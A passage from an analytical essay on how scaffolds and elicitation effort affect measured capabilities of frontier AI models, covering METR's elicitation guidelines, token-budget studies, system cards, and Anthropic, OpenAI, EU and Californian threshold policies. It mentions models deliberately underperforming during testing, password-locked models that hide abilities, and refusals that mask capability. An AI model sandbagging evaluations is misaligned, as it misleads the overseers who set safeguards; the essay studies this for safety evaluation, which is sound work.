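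The history is plausible, but it can't show how much any model gained from such training. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, on why agents suddenly improved around Christmas 2025. Kaiser said that the scaffold, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed, and that it was hard to tell which was responsible.

Training of this kind can shrink the release-day gap or widen it, depending on what the model learns. If it learns a general habit, such as checking its work, it can use that habit in any scaffold. It then performs better in a plain scaffold, and a general scaffold from an outside company adds less. A habit that depends on one scaffold's tools may be useless elsewhere. The gap widens if, for example, testers give the model an unfamiliar file editor and some of its edits fail, while users of the developer's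 own scaffold have no such trouble. ARC Prize's standard scaffold caused a similar problem by discarding reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep.

Outside testers have begun to allow for this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group changed its tools for newer OpenAI models in March 2026 to account for Codex's native tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 results in Codex.

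A model does not always perform best in its native scaffold, the one its developer built. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports higher scores in native scaffolds, but Arjmandi found no clear average advantage. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, Kimi K3 succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts in Codex, 19 in Claude Code and 17 in its native scaffold, Kimi Code. A difference of three could easily be luck, and Runta is a vendor that ran the test on its own platform.

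The investor Tunguz cites a much larger difference from tests by Endor Labs. GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% for working code in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, while Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. If GPT-5.5's 26-point difference is sound, testers who relied on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, would have badly underestimated the model. But several differences of that size in coding tests came from faulty connections or length limits, so someone should read the failed runs before crediting Cursor's design.

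### Whether stronger models need less

The most recent comparison across many models comes from Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending. In November 2026, Ramp published coding results for models in their native scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the three largest losses in the generic scaffold and the three smallest, and set them beside each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of strength:

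| Model | Strength index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Testers who used only the generic scaffold would have scored GPT-6.1 Terra almost ten points below what users could get immediately with its native scaffold, but they would not have underestimated Opus 5.5.

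These figures have no error bars. Every score is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 attempts per model and scaffold. If each attempt was a separate task, each change would have a standard error of about 3 points. The losses of nine or ten points would then be hard to explain by chance, though singling out the largest losses exaggerates them a little. Opus's gain and Fable's loss would be indistinguishable from zero.

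Across all 13 models in micjm's analysis, stronger models tended to lose less (p = 0.051). Strength accounted for about 30% of the variation, a correlation of 0.55. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.85, so the trend could be strong or absent.

A model's loss may also depend more on its developer than on its strength. Both OpenAI models in the table lost 9.8 points, although Terra is twice as strong as Luna on the index. Neither Anthropic model lost more than half a point. Terra and Muse Wonder are almost equally strong, but their losses differ by nine points. OpenAI may train its models to depend more on their native tools, or its scaffold may add more than the others. Comparing several models of different strengths from each company would help separate these explanations.

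Other evidence supports a limited version of the claim that stronger models need less scaffolding. Wang's results fit it for planning and specialised tools. The GAIA experiment fits it for Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with no scaffold or tools, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. An olympiad problem fits into a single prompt and requires no outside information, so a scaffold can add little once the model can plan and check its own argument. By contrast, a model that has to find a flaw in a running website will always need a way to access the site.

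Plain scaffolds have also come close to the maximum score on one coding benchmark. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported a score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified in the news list on the SWE-bench site. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Opus 5 at 97% with the same scaffold, which leaves at most three points for a richer one to add. However, some of that rise may come from models remembering fixes from their training data, in which case they hardly need a scaffold to find them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks or their solutions have appeared in training data.

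### Letting the model tune its own scaffold

If a model could do the retuning itself, the weeks between release and full use might shrink to hours. The procedure would follow the same order as the manual one:

1. Run the new model in the existing scaffold on a set of practice tasks.
2. Give the model the scaffold's code and the records of the runs, including the failures.
3. Let it rewrite the code.
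4. Run the new version on the practice tasks, and keep it only if it does better.

*Self-Harness* takes a similar approach, in which the model proposes limited changes based on its own failed runs. But a review on the site luna-shi warns that the reported gains may be somewhat too high because the tasks held back for evaluation were not an untouched final test.

Lehmann and Vahdati's study, first posted in October 2026, kept its test games out of the tuning. It covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each. In each of the 27 attempts, the model used OpenCode to write a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 from a nearly empty folder. It then received the records from five practice games and revised its scaffold twice, without human help. The researchers ran all 81 scaffold versions on the five practice games and the 20 test games, a total of 2,025 evaluations.

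The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 on the unseen ones, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Fifteen of the 27 scaffolds did better on the unseen games after revision and 12 did worse. Individual scores could change a lot in either direction. One scaffold that GPT-5.6 Sol had built rose from 29% to 54% after Sol changed the scaffold's memory handling and action limits. Another of Sol's scaffolds fell from 44% to 22%, while its cost dropped from $31 to $7 a game.

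One problem was that the models always changed the scaffold, even though they were allowed to keep the existing version. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the practice games would have raised the gain on unseen games to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the last step of the procedure, keeping a change only if it helps, is useful.

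The study does not yet show that automatic tuning can speed up the use of a new model. Every scaffold started from almost nothing and was built by the model that would use it, whereas on release day developers would start with a mature scaffold tuned for an older model. Two revisions may also be too few. The small average gain does not rule out a useful effect, because with 27 attempts the study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. Another round of revision would probably be affordable, since Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that it would cost about $5,200 for all 27 scaffolds, or less than $200 each.

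The models' own scaffolds also still performed much worse than the best human-designed ones. With Opus 5, the twice-revised versions averaged 40% on the unseen games, while *Tycho* reached 100% at the same reasoning effort. Sol scored close to zero when it played using scaffolds that a Claude Sonnet model had built, so a bad enough scaffold can hide nearly all of a strong model's ability.

GPT-6 Astra did far better with scaffolds it built itself, scoring between 92.6% and 97.6%. A sufficiently capable model may therefore be able to write itself a good scaffold on the day of its release. This would have helped Astra's users little, because the model already did at least as well with ARC Prize's general adapter.

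## How testers try to draw out full capability before release

Before a new model's release, testers have to do much of the work of fitting a scaffold to it, often within days, while scaffold builders can spend weeks on this after the release. Testers then have to estimate how much more capability others could draw out of the model.

### The bound that testers need

A safety decision depends on the most that a capable outsider could achieve with a model, using any scaffold they could download, buy or build. Testers therefore need an upper bound on that capability, but a test score is only the best result that one team reached.

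*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how far a person could push a model towards a dangerous result by prompting it, scaffolding it or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might act in conditions unlike the test, for example if it had deliberately underperformed during testing. Ready-made scaffolds are mostly relevant to human-bounding elicitation.

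In human-bounding elicitation, the developer hires a red team to play the attacker. The team's results bound what real attackers could do with the model if the team is at least as capable as they are. In Redwood Research's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. No red team can match everyone who works on open-source agents, but Redwood argues that it doesn't need to, because the team can use whatever those people publish, just as a terrorist can. When better scaffolds appear, the developer repeats the tests. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

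The argument is convincing for public scaffolds but weaker for private ones. If an intelligence service had a system as good as XBOW's, the red team couldn't download it to use in its tests. The bound also has to be renewed by further testing, so a developer that tests only once, at release, has no bound on what people can do with the scaffolds available six months later.

### An elicitation effort, step by step

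METR published the first full set of guidelines for this work in 2024, mainly for tests of whether a model could act autonomously. It wanted a score that reflects what people could plausibly reach by improving the agent, without requiring the testers to make every improvement themselves. METR had not yet run a complete test this way and presented its advice as informed guesswork. For a model that might be able to break into computer networks, the work would go roughly like this:

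1. Choose scaffolds and tools. At the least, the model should be able to reason in writing, run commands, see the results and keep a long history within its context window. Testers try several scaffolds and use the best.
2. Tune on practice tasks, keeping a separate set of test tasks out of sight.
3. Read the failed runs and sort the failures by whether more work would fix them.
4. Set the budget of tokens, time and attempts, and tell the agent what it is.
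5. Run the held-out tasks.
6. Report the score, the reasons for the failures and anything suspicious.

The third step is the most distinctive part of METR's method. It uses three categories:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Repair it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
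| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or leave it if a repair on the practice tasks did not carry over |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would prevent it on nearly any task. METR suggested that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct such a failure.

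Suppose an agent attempts 100 held-out tasks and completes 50. Testers who don't read the runs would report 50%. Suppose other testers read the failed runs and find 12 spurious failures, 8 tradeoffs and 30 real failures. Under METR's guidelines, they could report 62% by counting the spurious failures as successes, or 70% by also counting the tradeoffs. These figures are deliberately high, since a run that failed because of a cut-off instruction might have failed later anyway. If the testers instead repaired and reran the 12 spurious failures, and these succeeded as often as the other runs (50 of 88), they would add about seven successes, for a score of 57%.

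Tuning could continue indefinitely, so METR gave a stopping rule. Once testers have dealt with all spurious failures, they may stop when they have addressed every major type of failure, or when they have addressed the five biggest causes and new ones keep appearing.

METR also planned for testers who would prefer a low score. Discarding or repeating runs must never lower the total score, and a third party can read the records to check how the testers classified each failure. Testers can also try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If their elicitation doesn't recover the ability, it probably misses others too. They should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team should later try to beat it, which would be one of the most direct ways to measure the elicitation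 gap.

### What has changed since 2024

The line between real and spurious failures has moved. In 2024, METR gave the difficulty of fitting a long task's history into the context window as an example of a real failure. But on ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and a searchable log helped GPT-5.5 similarly. Changing one setting may therefore fix some of the failures that testers leave unfixed today, and testers have no sure way to tell which.

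Testers have also made the procedure more formal. According to its *Science of Evaluations* page, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in October it explained why it analyses transcripts of its agents' runs.

Testers have also recently begun to run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that METR had never seen a public model solve, and METR concluded that the tasks could not provide that bound. Better elicitation can't solve this problem, because completing the hardest available tasks shows only that an agent's limit lies above them.

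By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined access to the model with information from the developer. An interview can reveal what a company's own staff achieve with a model in their best private scaffold, which outside tests would not show. But METR then depends on the company it is assessing, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's published summaries of both models.

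### How large a budget

In 2024, testers could often set a modest token limit without missing much of a model's capability. That stopped being true for hacking tasks around November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models with limits far above the usual, up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

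Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would record about 17% and could easily conclude that the model falls below a threshold it would pass with a larger budget.

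Old and new models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget seems to depend on the model. A token limit that barely affected last year's model may hide much of what this year's model can do. Such limits may also affect AISI's estimates of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the larger budget.

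Outside hacking, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, compares usual budgets with larger ones in a single ReAct scaffold, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
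| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. The small gain on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence that budgets don't matter there, since the budget grew by only 37% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench do seem to benefit little from larger budgets in this scaffold.

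The rules for submitting answers also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models try again added 9.3 points when they got no feedback and 25.2 points when the scaffold told them whether each answer was correct. Whether a tester should allow such feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in worked, while someone who follows a faulty laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports a consistent finding from AISI that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack.

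### What recent system cards report

The set-ups behind published safety tests still vary a great deal. Four from the autumn of 2026 show the range:

| Model | Tester | Scaffold, tools and evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Codex at Ultra reasoning effort, web access, up to 64 helpers | No ideas or guidance from the supervising experts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Three sets of hacking challenges in sandboxes | No public internet access |
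| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Access with visible reasoning, a few tasks, Anthropic's own results | Ten business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Access to the model, some information from Anthropic | An early version, assessed about seven weeks before release |

OpenAI's and Irregular's tests of Astra had different results on the hardest targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened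 target.

The targets differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of Codex, the helpers or the web access. Still, Irregular's result alone would have given less reason to place Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI also ran this test in a scaffold that its users already have, so a surprise on release day is less likely. The test banned expert guidance, which suits a threshold defined by attacks without human direction, but a skilled hacker working with Astra might do better than Astra did alone.

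OpenAI calls all of these results lower bounds and notes that other scaffolds, longer runs or further training could bring out more capability. This hardly affects the decision for cybersecurity, because Astra had already reached the highest threshold. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI placed Astra at High but below Critical, and for AI self-improvement, where Astra stayed below High.

Refusals can decide the outcome of a biology test. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted these as correct, the score rose to 90%. METR treats spurious failures the same way. The resulting estimate is deliberately high, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological knowledge for OpenAI, left refused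 questions out of its percentages. For some of its most dangerous tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained not to refuse.

In the summaries of its system cards, Anthropic put more weight on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and released. The September card reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal cyber tests. A comparison with an earlier model is reassuring only if scaffolds help both models about equally.

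Both companies use the hacking benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but readers can't safely compare scores across their cards unless the rules match. OpenAI's ExploitBench score credits everything a model achieved across five attempts, and small changes to its scoring and software since the previous card raised scores slightly.

### What holds testers back

Time is often the tightest limit. ARC Prize did not have time to run Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort. Going from high to maximum effort added only two points to Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-2, but it added eight points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold, so the missing run might have changed the results somewhat. AISI had too little time with Astra to finish its agentic tests of whether people could monitor the model.

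Money is a fairly small obstacle, at least for hacking tests. AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at its limit of 50 million tokens. One of its test sets has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost roughly $3,600, and running them in three scaffolds at three effort levels would cost about $32,000. A more expensive model would cost more to test. But each round of tuning has to wait for the previous runs to finish, however much money is available. If a run takes 29 hours, as Astra's first success against the browser did, a team with ten business days could fit in only about ten rounds, even if it worked through the weekend and needed no time to read the results.

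Testers may also have incomplete access to a model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some independent testers' prompts and that Anthropic's filters sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code the switch happened automatically and was recorded only in a separate log entry, so a careless tester could have credited Fable 5 with Opus's answers. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep every prompt for 30 days. The filters also apply to ordinary users, so a test with them in place is a fair measure of what most people can do, but a poor one of what someone could do after getting round them.

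Developers can invite companies like XBOW to test a model before release, but they can't invite attackers, so these tests also leave out the scaffolds that attackers keep private.

### What more effort has gained

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale and colleagues, has the clearest older measurement of how much effort on scaffolds matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points higher with the best public scaffold than with a simple one. The simple scaffold had a shell, Python and a file editor, stopped after 50 messages, and deleted its oldest messages when the context window filled. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecast gap for January 2026 was much smaller, at 55% versus 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench, so a small gap can mean that little effort has gone into improving them.

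One forecast put SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 at 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. By then Gemini 3 Pro had scored 74% in the plain mini-SWE-agent, two points less than in its developer's scaffold. These scaffolds differ from those in the forecast, but the expected 33-point gap had mostly disappeared because the plain score rose much faster than predicted. A tester who assumed the gap still held would have overestimated how much further elicitation could add on this benchmark.

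Testers can also get more effort by asking the public. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research opened two hacking competitions to teams running AI agents and offered prizes for good results. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes the first, which gave participants 48 hours for 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in the first competition and in the top 10% of about 8,000 in the second. The bounties totaled $7,500, far less than the cost of an in-house team.

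Palisade argues that testers' own efforts often fall short. One example it gives, in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, is an early test of attacks on computer memory. Models did poorly on it until Google's Project Naptime changed the set-up and reached 100%. The competitions show that outsiders can build strong agents quickly and cheaply, but not how much better outsiders are than professional testers, because no in-house team attempted the same challenges with the same models. A developer can't easily give an unreleased model to hundreds of strangers, but it could offer bounties on its current model and use the improvement as a guide to what its own testers are likely to miss on the next.

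Test results also depend on who or what operates the model. An earlier study at the research institute RAND found that people with AI help generally struggled with a set of hacking challenges and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved each one in under an hour. The models were newer, so the scaffold doesn't account for all of the improvement. But testers who want to know what a novice could do have to include the case where the novice installs a ready-made agent and lets it work.

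### Safety scores inside a scaffold

Developers also test models for behaviors such as bias and flattery, usually without a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether these scores hold when a model runs inside one. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each model answered both without a scaffold and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers in total.

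ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents made almost no difference on average. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no change. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1 points.

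Much of this may come from the wording of the questions. The benchmarks were largely multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts on. In a separate experiment, changing only the format and scoring of questions moved results by roughly 5 to 20 points. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect a change in the test rather than a less safe model.

Averages also hid opposite effects. On sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for those two models is one point. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which could have affected that model's results, but the overall drop under map-reduce remained when the analysis left Opus out. A bare model's safety score may hold under one scaffold but not another, and a developer who tested only with ReAct would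 not have seen either change.

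## What thresholds require and how they can allow for scaffolds

After the tests, a developer has to decide whether its model has reached a threshold, knowing that someone outside the company may have a better scaffold than any the testers tried. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies for this decision, and rules from the European Union and California now also apply. These policies and rules differ most in how they treat an old model used with a new scaffold.

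### Anthropic's policy before and after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The policy also required testers to use 1% of compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold.

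Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. In a review of the first year, available on its policy page (Anthropic 2026), it admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as picking the best of several answers. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict the right size with confidence. A single good scaffold might have exceeded a sixfold buffer anyway, since Davidson and colleagues found some improvements worth more than a twentyfold increase in training computation.

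The replacement was less exact but still demanding. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic could treat a model as below a threshold only if it was unlikely to reach that threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to test versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic left some safety margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service, in the months after the test.

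A scaffold that anyone can download on release day is not a surprising advance. If such a scaffold could take a model over the threshold, Anthropic could not have made the required case, whatever the model scored in Anthropic's own scaffold.

The 2025 policy also allowed for later gains in capability. Anthropic had to fully reassess a model once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent scaffolding had accumulated. It counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because frequent deadlines left teams too little time for thorough work.

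Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, has no rule on scaffolds or elicitation and no longer includes the headroom, the forecasts or the six-month trigger. It keeps the thresholds, but the full set of safeguards attached to them is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

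Anthropic now presents its evidence about capabilities in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly available models. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but it chooses the methods. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It does not have to publish one when someone outside the company builds a better scaffold for an existing model. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a scaffold that appears just after that date could go unexamined for almost seven months.

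When Anthropic (2026) introduced the rewrite, it said that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. It also publishes separate documents on its legal obligations, so it may still have a duty to elicit capabilities even though its main policy has no rule on elicitation.

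### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit about scaffolds. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. It promises to follow changes in elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed", but sets no deadline for doing so.

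OpenAI's framework has two levels of threshold. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests. The framework also requires a new assessment for an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, or for an existing model that gets significant new features. A major new scaffold of OpenAI's own can therefore trigger a new assessment without a new model.

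In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation. The new one repeats the lower-bound rule and adds that OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins", but does not specify their size. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

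Every six months, OpenAI checks whether to update its published report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. It may also run lighter tests when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed. OpenAI's examples of such reasons are further training, new integrations into its systems and serious incidents. A much better scaffold built outside OpenAI could also be a reason, though it is not among those examples.

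### European and Californian rules

The most direct rule on ready-made scaffolds is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods, including scaffolding and tools. Their elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could realistically do. It must also match the model's expected use, for example through equivalent scaffolding. Signatories work out the expected use by considering the products planned for the model and any they know of that already use similar models.

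The scaffolds that users can run a new model in on release day are those already in use with similar models. A signatory that tested only in a plain scaffold, knowing that its customers used a richer one, would struggle to defend its tests. The rule applies less strongly to scaffolds the signatory doesn't know about, such as a private hacking system.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A template by METR (2025), drawn mainly from the Code, shows what a company's framework could look like. It includes a section for estimates of when the company's models will reach higher levels of risk.

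California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The act leaves the choice of scaffold and the amount of elicitation to the developer. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so the wording matters. It would be easy to tell whether a company had kept a promise to test in the three most popular public scaffolds, but very hard to show that it had failed to use an "appropriate" margin.

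The company policies treat a new scaffold around an old model differently:

| Policy | What starts a new assessment | A better outside scaffold for an old model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated improvements | Covered by the six-month rule |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The next Risk Report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Not a trigger, though the next report may cover it |
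| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model or agent, major new features, or better elicitation techniques | Covered "as needed", with no deadline |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A six-monthly check, or reason to think the risk has changed | Covered if OpenAI notices and judges it important |

### A safety margin in numbers

A margin is the simplest way to allow for scaffolds that testers have not tried. Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers measure a new model at 45%. When users put earlier models into the best ready-made scaffolds, those models scored between 10 and 25 points more than the testers had measured. The new model would then score between 55% and 70% in use.

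The model counts as below the threshold if the developer adds the smallest past gain, 10 points, but above it if the developer adds the largest, 25 points. A gain of 15 points is enough to reach the threshold. If all gains between 10 and 25 points are equally likely, the chance of a gain of at least 15 is two in three, so it would be unwise to treat this model as below the threshold. If the developer adds 25 points, a model counts as below only if testers measure less than 35%.

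This margin works if the new model gains about as much from scaffolds as earlier ones did. A positive interaction can defeat it:

| Measured score | With the smallest past gain (10) | With the largest past gain (25) | With the largest gain plus an interaction of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| 33% | 43% | 58% | 68% |
| 20% | 30% | 45% | 55% |

The model in the middle row passes the test with the full margin, since 33 plus 25 is 58, but this leaves room for an interaction of less than two points. If scaffolds help it by 10 points more than they helped any earlier model, users will reach 68%, and the developer will have released it without the safeguards it needed. An error of that size is plausible, because on ARC-AGI-3 a forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol's gain fell about 11 points short of GPT-6 Astra's score, although the two models had played different sets of games.

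A margin can also be too small when there is no trend towards larger gains. If a developer has gains from only four earlier models, and the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, there is a one-in-five chance that it will exceed a margin set at the largest past gain. With nine earlier models, the chance falls to one in ten, but some of those models would be so old that their gains might be of little use for predicting the next one.

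The choice of scale can also change the decision, so the developer should settle it before the test. Suppose the 25-point gain came from a model that rose from 20% to 45%, an increase of 1.19 in log-odds. Adding 25 points to the 33% model's score gives 58%, which is below the threshold, but adding 1.19 in log-odds gives about 62%, which is above it.

Finally, a margin requires a test that the model has not already mastered. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, and no margin can be added to a perfect score. Because the original flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts assess the model on real systems.

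### Would a wide margin flag every model?

The main objection to wide margins is that they would put nearly every new model over the threshold. In the example, a 25-point margin lowers the effective threshold from 60% to 35%, which a typical new model might soon exceed. If every model gets the same warning, it no longer helps anyone decide which ones need attention. Anthropic's experience with biology shows how this can happen, since its models passed the quick tests but the results didn't settle whether the models were dangerous.

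False alarms are also a burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that seem unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's research used about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. A company that regularly bears such burdens for models that turn out to be harmless will be tempted to weaken the rule.

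The best reply is that a developer can respond to a warning without holding the model back. It can run more tests in better scaffolds, which would replace part of the margin with a measurement. It can also add cheap safeguards before release. Many of these can be reused for the next model, and Anthropic found that it could implement its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse at a reasonable cost. And if known scaffolds could take almost every new model over the threshold, flagging almost every model would be correct.

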